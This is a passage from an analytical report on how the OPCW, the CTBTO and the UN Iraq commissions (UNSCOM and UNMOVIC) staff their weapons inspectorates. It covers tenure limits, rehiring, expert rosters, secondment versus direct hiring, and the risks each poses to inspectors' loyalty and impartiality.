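They argue that every post given to a former employee is one that a newcomer cannot have. In the example above, openings for first-time inspectors fall from 14.3 a year to 11.4. They also argue that returning employees come from the countries that supplied staff in the past. Suppose that a region provided 5% of former inspectors but now wins 15% of first-time appointments. Without rehiring, it would eventually hold 15 of the 100 posts. If 20 posts went to former inspectors in proportion to their numbers, the region would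 hold one of those 20 and 12 of the other 80, or 13 in total.

The loss in this example would shrink over time, because the region's new inspectors would eventually become former inspectors who could also return. Rehiring slows a change in the make-up of the staff but does not stop it. That may not satisfy a government that has waited since 1997 for a fairer share. The delay would be longest if second terms lasted seven years.

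Extensions also reduce the number of openings, yet the same delegations were prepared to accept them, perhaps because they involved fewer posts and required showing that a specific task needed continuity. On the day it approved extensions, the Conference also set up an action plan on geographical representation. When the Executive Council allowed second terms in 2025, it argued that they would enlarge the pool of qualified candidates, and it told the Director-General to consider geography and gender balance in choosing among them. Second terms do enlarge the pool, but this does not answer the objection, because they add only people the OPCW has already employed.

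Another way to deal with the problem is to help more people from under-represented countries qualify. Inspectors need a background in chemistry, engineering, munitions or safety, and a country with hardly any chemical industry has few people with the right experience. In each of its decisions on rehiring, the Conference has asked the Director-General to use the OPCW's Associate Programme to help prepare potential applicants, including those from such countries. If enough of them became strong candidates, rehiring would be needed less and would disadvantage their regions less. But preparing candidates takes years, and the OPCW needed team leaders in 2023.

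All these exceptions are temporary. The Director-General has to report on them every year. OPCW's *Report of the 109th Session of the Executive Council* (2025) records that the Council considered and noted the report for 2024 in July 2025. The contract extensions come up for review after three years, and the second terms in 2027. The Conference was due to review the rehiring of inspectors at its thirty-first session. That session opened on 23 November 2026, according to *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026) by TASS, the Russian state news agency.

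### Keeping what people know

Since most inspectors will still have to leave, the OPCW also tries to keep some of their knowledge. In *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2019), the Conference asked the OPCW to use rehired inspectors for cross-training, handing over knowledge, adding to technical databases and mentoring others in inspection. In its 2024 vacancy notice for rehired team leaders, the OPCW accordingly promised to include coaching and knowledge transfer in each person's work plan.

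Databases are best for facts that mean the same to everyone. The OPCW Central Analytical Database holds validated data on chemicals, and the Executive Council approves what goes into it and what comes out. A new chemist can use an entry as well as the person who worked on it, even long after that person has left. Inspection reports, site plans and written procedures also remain after their authors leave. But a database contains only what someone thought to record. Experienced inspectors may not realise that they need to tell beginners about a habit such as always asking to see the maintenance log before the production log. They may also hesitate to record that a certain plant manager becomes vague when asked about a certain storeroom, especially if colleagues from many countries can read it.

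Handover is better suited to unfinished business, such as questions a state has not yet answered and what an inspector meant to check on the next visit. It works best when the old and new inspectors overlap. The seven-year limit makes this easier to plan, because the OPCW knows each inspector's latest possible leaving date from the day they start. The overlap still costs money, because two people draw salaries for one job. In an inspectorate with 100 posts and even turnover, a three-month overlap for each departure would take about 3.6 extra person-years every year. For the 35 inspectors who reached the limit in 2023, it would have taken almost nine person-years.

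Judgement is the hardest thing to pass on. A team leader has to decide when to press a reluctant host for access and when a discrepancy is only a clerical error. Junior inspectors can learn this by watching a good leader and then leading under supervision, which takes many inspections and enough experienced people to teach them. A wave of departures removes the mentors just when the most beginners need them, and rehired inspectors are useful mainly because they can fill that gap. But they also fill posts as team leaders, and if they do all the leading, the juniors will not have led a single inspection by the time the three years are up. This is a good reason for the Conference's rule that the OPCW must look for candidates to promote before it rehires anyone.

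Training can replace some of the missing field work. In the year or so before July 2025, 11 new inspectors completed their initial training and certification. The OPCW also ran courses in Slovakia and Serbia for inspectors and other staff who might have to work near chemical warfare agents. Eighteen inspectors role-played difficult negotiations on a UK-sponsored course.

For some tasks, inspectors can prepare almost only through exercises. A challenge inspection takes place when one member state asks the OPCW to inspect a site in another that it suspects of breaking the Convention. As of July 2025, no state had requested one since the Convention entered into force in 1997. Those 28 years are long enough for four full generations of inspectors under a seven-year limit, none of whom could pass on first-hand experience of the treaty's most confrontational type of inspection. The closest substitute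 is the OPCW's experience of other non-routine missions, including those in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The OPCW has created an Office of Special Missions, with a core group of staff, to run such operations. Staff who learn the work there will face the same limit, unless the Director-General uses one of the exceptions to keep them or bring them back.

The Director-General reported in 2025 that rehiring had had "a noticeable positive impact" on the OPCW's work, mainly through the sharing of knowledge and skills. This is plausible, but the OPCW note gives no figures for how many inspectors had returned or how much sooner their junior colleagues were ready to lead. The Secretariat also had an interest in reporting a benefit, since it wanted to keep and possibly expand its power to rehire. Member states have reviewed rehiring repeatedly and renewed it each time, even though some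 dislike it in principle, which is stronger evidence that the need is real. The renewals are weaker evidence that the knowledge is being passed on, because the OPCW would by now need fewer of the mentors back if mentoring had fully succeeded.

Every method of passing on judgement depends on having inspections to learn from. In November 2026 the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told the Conference that member states had failed to pay about 20 million euros that year, roughly a quarter of the budget. According to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1 due to lack of* (2026), she had asked every division to pause operational activities from 1 December while the organisation reviewed its plans for 2027. If the pause is long, junior inspectors will miss field experience, as their predecessors did in the pandemic, and the time will still count towards their seven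 years.

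## The CTBTO: a small secretariat and a roster of national experts

The IAEA and the OPCW employ inspectors all year because they have sites to visit all year. The CTBTO has no inspections to carry out yet, and would probably have few even if the test-ban treaty were in force. According to the CTBTO's *Training the third generation of on-site inspectors*, the organization has no standing inspectorate and relies on a roster of national experts who can join an inspection at short notice. A secretariat of about 300 people in Vienna runs the monitoring network and trains the experts on the roster.

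The roster is a cheap way to prepare for inspections that may never happen. But it works only if enough of the right experts can leave their jobs within days, which no real inspection has tested.

### The staff in Vienna

At the end of 2025 the secretariat had 325 staff on fixed-term appointments, 221 of them in the professional grades or above, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The two divisions that run the monitoring stations and the data centre employed 181 of the 325. The On-Site Inspection Division, which trains inspectors, develops their equipment and plans exercises, had 33 staff, including 25 professionals.

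In its advertisement for a head of human resources, the CTBTO (2026) linked its seven-year limit on service to staff rotation and knowledge transfer, and stressed the need for succession planning. By the same calculation as for the OPCW, the limit removes about 32 of the 221 professionals each year, and three or four of the 25 in the inspection division.

This is awkward for a division whose biggest events, the large field exercises of 2014 and 2026, are 12 years apart. If the CTBTO applied the limit without exception, nobody on the professional staff during the first exercise could have stayed until the second. The roster has no such limit, and some of its members finished their training before 2016. The CTBTO set up the roster to supply people for inspections, but the roster may also preserve knowledge of past exercises for longer than the secretariat can.

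The CTBTO also hires people for shorter periods. According to its guidance for applicants, staff on short-term appointments may serve up to 729 days, usually to help with a project or a sudden increase in work. Consultants may work up to 130 days in total, or 26 working weeks, and mainly give advice, write reports or run training courses. As at the IAEA, consultants are not staff under the organization's regulations.

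### Experts whom governments provide

Governments provide some of the people who work at the secretariat free of charge. In 2025 Australia, France, South Korea and Russia provided cost-free experts and junior professional officers, according to CTBTO's *Voluntary Contributions* (2025). That summary does not give how many there were or separate the experts from the junior officers.

The CTBTO's *Voluntary Contributions Resources* classes cost-free experts as contributions in kind, alongside equipment. The CTBTO deducts 7% for support costs from cash contributions of more than $10,000, but not from contributions in kind. If a state gave $200,000 for a post, $14,000 would go to support costs. The charge gives donors a small reason to send a person instead of money, although money would leave the CTBTO freer to choose whom to hire.

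The staff rules also make it easier for experts to go home. Seconded national experts and junior professional officers don't have to join the United Nations pension fund if they have adequate cover elsewhere, such as a national scheme. This makes sense for someone spending two or three years in Vienna in the middle of a career at a national laboratory. But the expert's pension, like the next job, may then depend on the home government.

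Governments sometimes pay for posts closely tied to inspections. In early 2025 Canada agreed to give the CTBTO two radiation imagers and pay for a geospatial information management officer. Inspection teams use the CTBTO's geospatial system to decide where to search, plan each trip into the field and combine the results. An officer who helps run it could therefore affect what a team notices, much as a cost-free image analyst can at the IAEA.

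### How an expert joins the roster

The CTBTO calls the people on its roster surrogate inspectors, because nobody can become an inspector under the treaty until it enters into force. Most need a government's backing. In 2016, when the CTBTO wanted 50 more, it told states to nominate candidates in a formal diplomatic note and to confirm their support in writing (*Information and guidance for candidates for the 3rd OSI training cycle*). It then chose among the nominees by expertise, health, command of English, geographical distribution and gender balance. The CTBTO can also put its own staff on the roster.

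Candidates had to know at least one of seven groups of techniques, such as measuring radioactivity, detecting the aftershocks of an explosion or using seismic surveys to find underground cavities. The CTBTO was also interested in pilots, field medics and people who could set up a camp quickly. It wanted people used to field work and suggested looking for them in scientific institutes, government agencies, armed forces and civil protection services.

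The training was designed to fit around a job. It took up to 15 weeks, spread over about three and a half years, with online study before each course. Trainees began with five weeks on inspection methods, safety and field logistics, and then specialised. They finished with a week on leadership and negotiation and a two-week field exercise. A new IAEA inspector, by comparison, gets about 26 weeks of training and completes it in about six months.

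The CTBTO paid for trainees' travel and accommodation, while their employers presumably kept paying their salaries. If all 50 trainees attended for 15 weeks, their employers gave up more than 14 person-years of work. Candidates had to promise to be available for the whole training cycle, but the CTBTO did not ask them or their employers to promise that they would be available for inspections.

It finished that cycle in 2021 and has since moved to a "linear" programme, which admits newcomers along the way through regional introductory courses every two years and includes refresher training. A steady intake should help the roster avoid the waves of departures that have troubled the OPCW. By November 2023 the programme had 77 trainees from 37 states, according to CTBTO's *Surrogate Inspector Trainees Gain Valuable Insights with new OSI Training Programme*.

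Their early courses combined technical work with practice dealing with the inspected state. In one exercise, trainees planned a field trip, navigated to points on a military training ground, took environmental samples and negotiated with an instructor who played a local official. They then went through decontamination, handed over their samples and data, and reported their findings. By the end of 2025 the programme had 96 trainees.

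CTBTO's *On-Site Inspection Training* puts the roster at about 170 people, but the annual report lists 140 members at the end of 2025, in addition to the 96 trainees. The difference between 170 and 140 may reflect people who have left, since a surrogate inspector stays on the roster only while the nominating state maintains the designation and the inspector remains fit and keeps their skills current. The members and trainees together came from 74 states, so well over half of the treaty's signatories had nobody in either group.

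### What the roster saves and what it costs

Hiring forty permanent inspectors, enough for one full inspection team, would add 18% to the CTBTO's professional staff and more than double its inspection division. They would have no real inspections to do. Member states have frozen the CTBTO's budget for 2026 and 2027 without allowing for inflation, and would be unlikely to pay for the extra staff.

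A roster also gives the CTBTO experts who use their techniques in their ordinary work. In late 2025, 13 experts from seven states joined a field test in a cave area in Slovakia, where they tried distributed acoustic sensing. This method uses a fibre-optic cable as a long line of vibration sensors. The CTBTO had never used it in an active seismic survey for inspections, and China provided much of the technical support. An inspectorate that relied only on its own staff would probably take longer to learn about such methods, and longer still to master them.

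A geophysicist's ordinary job rarely involves negotiating with officials who want to keep visitors out, or documenting everyone who has handled a sample so that a hostile government cannot claim someone tampered with it. These inspection skills fade between courses, so from October to December 2025 the CTBTO marked every roster member as "pending refresher" until they had passed two timed remote tests. Such tests can check whether people remember the procedures, but not whether they can still use them in the field under pressure from officials.

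The roster also leaves an inspector's pay and promotion, before and after any inspection, to their main employer, which may be a government ministry or a weapons laboratory. The nominating state can end their time as a surrogate inspector by withdrawing the designation. The inspector therefore has a reason to keep that state satisfied, as does a cost-free expert whose donor must agree to an extension.

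### From a request to an inspection

After the treaty enters into force, states would nominate experts as inspectors under Part II of its Protocol, and the Director-General could nominate members of the secretariat. The secretariat would send the list of nominees to all states, and each state would have 30 days to object to anyone on it. A nominee could not inspect in the territory of a state that had objected to them, but could still inspect elsewhere.

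Any state that had joined the treaty could then request an inspection wherever it suspected a nuclear explosion. Inspections would matter most for small explosions. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the monitoring network could detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT anywhere in the world, but would never detect every explosion with a yield close to zero (Chernenko, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*).

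The treaty gives its Executive Council 96 hours to decide on a request, and the inspection team must reach the country within six days of the request. If the secretariat waited for the Council's decision before calling people up, it might have only two days to assemble the team. It would probably contact them earlier, but they would still have less than a week to arrange their absence with their employers. An inspection can last 60 days, and the Council can allow up to 70 more, so they might be away for about four months.

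The Director-General would choose the team from the list. No more than 40 members may be in the inspected country at once, except during drilling. None may be citizens of the inspected state or of the state that requested the inspection. This nationality rule protects the team's impartiality but can exclude some of the best experts. AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning to* (2026) recounts that in late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting nuclear tests. If the treaty had been in force and the United States had requested an inspection in Russia, the team could not have included experts from the two countries with the largest nuclear arsenals.

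A roster of 140 may not be enough to fill a team of 40, because the team needs the right mix of skills. Suppose that it needs four specialists in each of the seven groups of techniques and that the roster has twelve in each. If every specialist has an even chance of being free, the chance that at least four of the twelve are free is 92.7% for one group and 0.927⁷, or about 59%, for all seven. In roughly four cases out of ten, the team would be short of at least one kind of specialist, even though half the roster would be free on average.

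A small improvement in availability would solve this problem. If each specialist had a two-in-three chance of being free, the chance of filling all seven groups would rise to about 97%. An agreement with employers to release people quickly might therefore do more good than training another 50 experts without one.

These figures assume that experts become unavailable independently of one another, which is probably too optimistic. A suspected nuclear explosion would be an international crisis. Governments would want their own seismologists and radiation experts to tell them what had happened, so many of the people the CTBTO needed could become unavailable at the same time.

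After the inspection, the experts would go back to their usual jobs. This makes recruitment easier, because nobody has to give up a career to inspect. But the CTBTO would have no say in where they worked or whom they advised, and would have to arrange any later discussion of the case around their other duties.

### What the exercises have tested

Exercises are the only evidence so far of how the roster works. In June and July 2024 the CTBTO held a three-week exercise in Hungary to prepare for a larger one. According to the CTBTO (2024), more than 130 people from 42 countries took part, and a team of 40 surrogate inspectors had 382 square kilometres of hilly country to search. Forty is the treaty's normal maximum, so the CTBTO has shown that it can assemble a full-sized team from its roster when it has time to plan.

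The larger exercise was planned for Sri Lanka in 2025. Sri Lanka told the CTBTO that February that it could not host the exercise, and Namibia agreed to host it in 2026. Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) describes it as the third exercise of its kind in the organisation's 30 years, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014.

The Namibian exercise began on 10 October 2026 with about 250 participants and some 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). The participants included surrogate inspectors, other national experts, CTBTO staff and outside evaluators. Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026) reported in mid-October that teams had started searching about 900 square kilometres for sites that the organisers had planted. The exercise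 was still under way on 5 November and was due to end on 20 November.

Floyd told Chernenko that experts from more than 60 countries attended the exercise, including some from Russia, which withdrew its ratification of the treaty in 2023. One group acted as the inspection team, while others played officials of the inspected state and of the states that had requested the inspection. Floyd valued this realism because planners cannot foresee everything on paper. It is also encouraging that experts from countries on bad terms with one another were willing to work together.

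The news reports from Namibia give no figures for how many surrogate inspectors turned down an invitation, and little detail on how well the team worked together. Even a perfect turnout would be weak evidence that people could come at short notice, because the CTBTO (2025) announced in November 2025 that the exercise would take place in October and November 2026, which gave participants most of a year to arrange their absence.

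The leaders also had unusually good preparation for working together. The CTBTO had chosen the team leaders and their deputies by July 2025, when they met in London for two days of training in leadership and decision-making. They had two online mentoring sessions later that year. In a real inspection, the Director-General might have to appoint whichever qualified leader was free and acceptable to the inspected state, to lead people who had never worked together. Their common training would mean that everyone knew the same procedures, but they would have to learn one another's strengths during the inspection.

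A surprise call-up would test availability better and cost very little. The CTBTO could write to everyone on its roster on a Monday, ask who could travel by Friday with an employer's written consent, count the replies in each speciality, and then cancel the trip.

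## Loyalty and impartiality: what secondment puts at risk and what direct hiring does not cure

No one on the CTBTO's roster has yet had to choose between the organisation and the government that nominated them. Some United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq did face that conflict of loyalty. The UN also used first secondment and then direct hiring there, for much the same job. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM, 1991 to 1999) relied mainly on staff whom governments lent and paid. Its successor, the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), hired its own staff.

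### Experts on loan in Iraq

The Security Council created UNSCOM in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme. Most people expected the job to take about a year, and the commission began with no approved budget and no permanent posts, so governments lent it almost all its staff, in New York and on the inspection teams. According to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, the first team was in Iraq within two months.

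Without secondment, UNSCOM would have struggled to find the right people as quickly. Few people have made nerve agents in bulk or put bacteria into weapons, and those few come from a handful of states. Many governments sent their best experts in the early years, but later they tended to send less experienced ones. UNSCOM could not always get the same inspectors back for a follow-up visit, so newcomers spent much of their time learning about plants and officials that their predecessors already knew. Chief inspectors had three days of training before a mission, and everyone else learned on the job.

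When an inspectorate depends heavily on one government, its honest mistakes are also likely to be seen as deliberate. UNSCOM had no full-time biologist until 1994, although Iraq had run a biological weapons programme. In the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000), Duelfer, the American who was UNSCOM's deputy chairman from 1993, called this a big oversight. He said Iraqi officials assumed that Washington was deliberately avoiding the subject to prolong sanctions.

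Duelfer's job shows how secondment can divide someone's loyalties without any misconduct. The State Department seconded him, and governments regarded the deputy's post as American from the start. Washington offered a few names to the chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, who interviewed Duelfer and chose him. Duelfer was valuable partly because he could explain what officials in Washington really wanted. When an interviewer asked whether by "we" he meant the Americans or UNSCOM, he answered that he had "a divided mind on this". But he also took the commission's side against his own government. In late 1995 he thought Washington was failing to provide the help it had promised for an inspection, and he persuaded Ekéus to cancel the inspection in protest.

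Iraq saw the American role as a weakness it could exploit. In October 1997 it barred American inspectors and complained that there were too many "Anglo-Saxons". Russia then proposed giving UNSCOM five deputy chairmen, one for each permanent member of the Security Council. The Council did not agree, which was probably for the best, since the change would have given UNSCOM five deputies with divided loyalties instead of one.

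### What the spying reports established

Iraq had long claimed that UNSCOM was gathering intelligence for its enemies. In January 1999, a few weeks after American and British air strikes on Iraq, newspapers reported evidence that this was at least partly true. Gellman (1999) wrote in the Washington Post that the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, had what he considered convincing evidence that inspectors had helped the United States eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Richard Butler, the Australian who had succeeded Ekéus, denied it. "Are we spies? Absolutely not!" he said, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999).

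American officials admitted to Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, that the United States had received intelligence from the inspectors, but said it was only a by-product of their work. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the United States, at UNSCOM's request, had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the security services' coded radio messages. The United States gave Butler and Duelfer the parts that concerned hidden weapons and kept the rest. American officials blamed Iraq for this overlap, because the same services guarded both the weapons and the regime. The newspapers also reported that the material had helped the United States choose targets for the December air strikes.

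In March, Gellman (1999) described a second operation, which UNSCOM had not authorised and did not know about. In 1996, when the commission changed how it received pictures from its cameras at distant sites, American technicians installed the new equipment and hid antennas in it that could pick up Iraqi military communications. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* adds, citing the Post, that these technicians were intelligence operatives and that at least two others, on loan from the American government to run the cameras, worked for the CIA. The White House would not say whether it had hidden the operation from UNSCOM. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that Annan, Butler and Ekéus all denied knowing of such an operation. The evidence for this more serious charge therefore comes from unnamed officials and classified documents rather than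 a public admission.

Other claims have weaker support. Scott Ritter, a former American inspector, wrote that nine CIA officials were on a team in Iraq during an attempted coup in June 1996 and might have organised it, but he did not prove all his claims. TIME reported, from interviews with intelligence and military officials, that an operative from the Pentagon's intelligence agency had entered Iraq with an UNSCOM team.

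Secondment contributed much more to the problem in the camera operation than in the radio interception. UNSCOM asked for the interception and then lost control of what it produced, which could also have happened to a commission with its own staff. In the camera operation, a government reportedly used technicians it had lent to the UN to get inside the UN's equipment. Hiring the technicians directly would have made this harder. But the commission also relied on governments for much of its equipment, and an honest employee might not have noticed an extra antenna.

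Iraq had hidden weapons programmes from inspectors since 1991 and stopped the inspections in August 1998, months before these reports appeared, so the spying did not cause its obstruction. But the reports gave Iraq an argument that other governments found hard to dismiss. Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition, and Butler announced that he would not seek another term. The UK Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002* attributes the decision to replace UNSCOM to allegations that it was not impartial and that Western agencies had used it to spy. Inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002.

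### What UNMOVIC changed, and the price

In March 1999 a UN panel on Iraqi disarmament advised using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible. More than half of its 20 members came from UNSCOM, so the advice came partly from insiders. The Security Council created UNMOVIC that December, and its first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, followed the advice in an organisational plan published by the UN (2000).

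| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Mostly on loan from governments | UN employees on fixed-term contracts |
| Extra inspectors | Lent by governments for each mission | Roster members on short-term UN contracts |
| Experts paid by governments | The usual arrangement | Only in special circumstances, with the chairman's approval |
| Intelligence | UNSCOM and governments both supplied it | Governments could supply it but received none |
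| Training | Three days for chief inspectors, none for others | Several weeks for every inspector |
| Satellite images | Almost all from governments | Bought commercially, with some from governments |
| First inspection | Within two months | Almost three years after its creation |

UN contracts brought UNMOVIC's staff under Article 100 of the Charter, so they were not allowed to take instructions from governments. The contracts also made it harder for a government to know who worked for the commission. In a written answer to the UK Parliament (2002), a minister said that seven British citizens worked full-time for UNMOVIC "as far as we are aware", and that the commission did not have to tell the government whom it hired.

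UNMOVIC waited three years because Iraq refused to let it in, not because it hired its staff directly. It used the time to recruit and train people, so nobody knows how fast it could have started from nothing, but it would almost certainly have been slower than UNSCOM. Even the IAEA, with its long-established recruitment system, needs well over a year to put a new inspector in the field.

The UN also lost experienced people through the change of employer. By April 2000 about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left, and those who remained had to compete with all other applicants for the new posts. UNMOVIC eventually kept perhaps a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff. When inspections began, the teams in Iraq and the analysts writing reports for the Security Council competed for the few people who knew the subject well.

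States also tried to influence who got the jobs. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, reported from one of its policy forums that some Security Council members wanted to placate Iraq by keeping experienced arms-control professionals out of UNMOVIC, and that Blix was resisting them. Under direct hiring, governments could no longer choose which inspectors to send, but they could still lobby the person who hired them.

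UNMOVIC concedes that the one-way rule for intelligence may have discouraged some governments from sharing information. A government that hands over a secret usually wants to know whether it was useful. Personal connections also helped. In February 1995 Duelfer used his contacts in Washington to reach a former head of Iraqi military intelligence who had fled to northern Iraq, and the interview gave UNSCOM new reason to doubt Iraq's declarations. An inspector without such contacts might never have met him. But Duelfer told the Yale-UN Oral History Project that by 1995 UNSCOM knew far more about Iraq's weapons than the United States or any other government, so an inspectorate probably needs foreign intelligence most when it is new.

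UNMOVIC's own history acknowledges the appeal of free staff but concludes that hiring on fixed-term contracts is better, because people suspect that seconded staff are loyal to their governments first. Rosenberg (2004), in *Enforcing WMD Treaties*, argues that direct hiring and thorough training made UNMOVIC's inspectors better prepared than the American teams that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion. The results give her argument some support. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in less than four months. Neither UNMOVIC nor the IAEA found convincing evidence of weapons of mass destruction, and a later American search with 1,400 specialists found no stockpiles.

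UNMOVIC's independence made its findings harder to dismiss as the work of spies, but powerful governments still did not wait for them. The invasion of Iraq began within days of UNMOVIC's last inspection.

### The UN restricts free staff

Like many parts of the UN, UNSCOM used gratis personnel, the UN's term for people governments provide free of charge. At the end of October 1996 the UN had 442 of them, not counting interns and other long-established categories, according to the UN's *Summary Record of the 50th Meeting* (1997). Peacekeeping had 141, the war-crimes tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda had 87, and UNSCOM had 112, who came from only 16 states.

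Developing countries objected to the use of gratis personnel in March 1997. Tanzania's representative, speaking for China and the Group of 77, then a bloc of 132 developing countries, said that the bloc supplied only one of the 63 gratis personnel at the tribunals and 32 of the 125 in peacekeeping. Poorer states could not afford to keep experts in New York. He added that some governments pressed for cuts to the UN's budget while defending the use of free staff. Cuba's representative went further and accused certain states of wanting to infiltrate the Secretariat, influence its decisions and obtain sensitive information (UN press release, 1997).

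The donors defended secondment on practical grounds. The European Union said that the tribunals' prosecutor could not have achieved the same results without investigators and lawyers on loan. The United States warned that paying for all these posts would break the UN's budget ceiling.

That September the General Assembly adopted resolution 51/243 without a vote. According to the UN's *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1997), the resolution allowed such personnel only to provide very specialised expertise that the UN lacked or to give urgent, temporary help with a new or expanded task. The UN could no longer seek them to save money. It had to tell all member states about each opening, and the people it accepted had the same duties as staff.

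Within a year the number of people in the restricted category fell from 295 to 134, according to the UN's *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1998). UNSCOM's experts were not among them, because the UN had come to count them as a separate category, exempt from the restriction. Their number still fell from 109 to 18, in the year Iraq stopped the inspections.

The resolution did much less to spread the remaining places among countries. Members of the Group of 77 had supplied about a quarter of the free staff in peacekeeping before the resolution, and supplied 17 out of 100 in September 1998. Their experts had mostly been on short contracts, which may explain why more of them left in the first year. The United States alone still provided 19 of the 134 free staff across the whole UN.

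Reducing free staff also took away military expertise. The peacekeeping department planned to open 106 posts to ordinary recruitment, according to a UN press release (1998). By October 1998 the European Union was warning of a "dangerous setback" if too much military and police expertise disappeared, while Jordan, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, said that its members were still under-represented in the department (both in another UN press release, 1998). Open recruitment is fairer in principle, but changing who works in a department takes more than a year.

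### When a lender withdraws its consent

Two legal cases tested how far a government controls the career of someone it has lent. Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet citizen, worked for the UN in New York on a fixed-term contract that described him as on secondment from his government. In February 1983 he applied for asylum in the United States and resigned from Soviet service. The UN barred him from its offices and later declined to renew his contract. The General Assembly had promised that staff with five years of good service would be properly considered for a career post, and Yakimetz argued that the UN had not done this for him.

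The UN Administrative Tribunal, which then heard disputes between the organisation and its staff, rejected his claim in 1984. The International Court of Justice reviewed the ruling and advised in 1987, by eleven votes to three, that the tribunal had made no error about the Charter. Neither body ruled out a secondee becoming a career official. But the tribunal treated secondment as an agreement between the government, the organisation and the official, which no party could change alone. A secondee who breaks with their government can therefore lose the international job along with the one at home. Every secondee can see this, so the government may never need to threaten them.

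In *Qiu, Zhou and Yao* (1990), the tribunal limited this power. The UN had let three Chinese staff members go because their government would not agree to let them stay. The tribunal found that calling someone a secondee was not enough without a real agreement on the terms. The three had never been on a genuine secondment, so the UN should not have treated China's consent as decisive.

An inspectorate that borrows staff should therefore settle the terms in writing before anyone starts work. The agreement could let the inspectorate extend the loan or hire the person permanently without asking the lender again. It could also forbid the lender to recall an inspector during an inspection. Some governments would refuse to lend anyone on these terms, but their refusal would at least suggest that they wanted to keep control over the people they lent.

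### Pressure on direct hires

The removal of José Bustani shows that states can also put pressure on an organisation that hires its own inspectors. Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the OPCW's first Director-General, and in 2000 its members reappointed him for a term lasting until 2005. The United States, the largest contributor to the budget, then accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said that Washington really objected to his attempts to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have opened the country to OPCW inspectors. In April 2002 the member states dismissed him at a special session by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

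The administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears OPCW staff cases, ruled in 2003 that Bustani's dismissal was unlawful. It reasoned that international officials, including the head of an organisation, cannot be independent if states may remove them at will. It awarded him compensation, but his successor was already in office. The ruling did less for the inspectors who had worked under him, because their contracts depend on the Director-General and they had just seen how quickly member states could replace one.

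The dispute over Douma, a Syrian town, concerns the inspectors themselves. In April 2018 dozens of people died there in an apparent chemical attack. An OPCW fact-finding mission concluded in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine. Internal documents then leaked, including an engineering assessment that two gas cylinders at the scene had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from the air.

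An OPCW inquiry into the leak, published in February 2020, found that two former inspectors had breached their duty of confidentiality. According to the OPCW, one had played only a minor supporting role in the mission, and the other had left before the mission did most of its analysis. The Director-General, Fernando Arias, said they were not whistle-blowers but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. The inspectors and their supporters said managers had suppressed evidence that did not fit the conclusion, including the engineering assessment and toxicologists' doubts about chlorine. They also rejected the OPCW's account of the inspectors' roles.

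In 2023 another OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. This supports the mission's conclusion about the attack but does not show whether managers had treated the two inspectors' objections fairly. Both men were direct hires, which did not stop managers from distorting a finding, if the inspectors' account is right, or inspectors from breaching confidentiality, if the OPCW's is. An inspectorate could reduce both risks by letting any team member file a signed technical objection and having outside specialists answer it, which would give inspectors who disagree an alternative to leaking.

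The pull of a future job at home is strongest near a tenure limit. In an inspectorate of 100 people with a seven-year limit and equal intakes each year, about 29 are within two years of having to leave. David Kay, who led nuclear inspections in Iraq as an IAEA employee in 1991, and Duelfer, who was on loan to UNSCOM, each later ran the American government's search for Iraqi weapons. Their careers show that a direct hire and a secondee from the same country may end up hoping to please the same employer, though not that either man was biased as an inspector.

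A secondee is in some ways more secure than a direct hire, because they can return to their old job. A direct hire whose contract is ending may have to impress a future employer, and nobody has to declare a job they only hope to get. Longer contracts would delay the problem, but only a career appointment until retirement would largely remove it.

### How a state can refuse an inspector

Before inspectors can work in a country, its government can object to them by name. This procedure, called designation, lets a state keep out inspectors it believes are spies, but also ones who are good at the job.

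Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the agency proposes an inspector and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. The state can later withdraw its acceptance. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board of Governors. Many states have also signed an additional protocol, which gives the agency wider access and under which three months' silence counts as acceptance.

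The OPCW sends its members a list of inspectors, and each person on it counts as accepted unless a state objects in writing within 30 days. States can object later, but once the OPCW has announced an inspection, the host cannot remove a listed inspector from the team. The test-ban treaty has a similar rule for the CTBTO. These rules prevent a government from waiting to see who is coming and then rejecting the person it fears most, though it can still object to that person in advance.

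In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, said they made up about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran and included experts in uranium enrichment. He condemned the decision as disproportionate. Iran replied that its safeguards agreement gave it the right to do so, and accused the United States and three European governments of misusing the agency's Board for political ends.

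These inspectors were the agency's own employees, but the host state could still refuse them. The agency kept them on its staff but could no longer use them in the country they knew best. Secondees are probably even easier to refuse, since the host can point to the government that pays them, though a state can refuse an inspector without a good argument.

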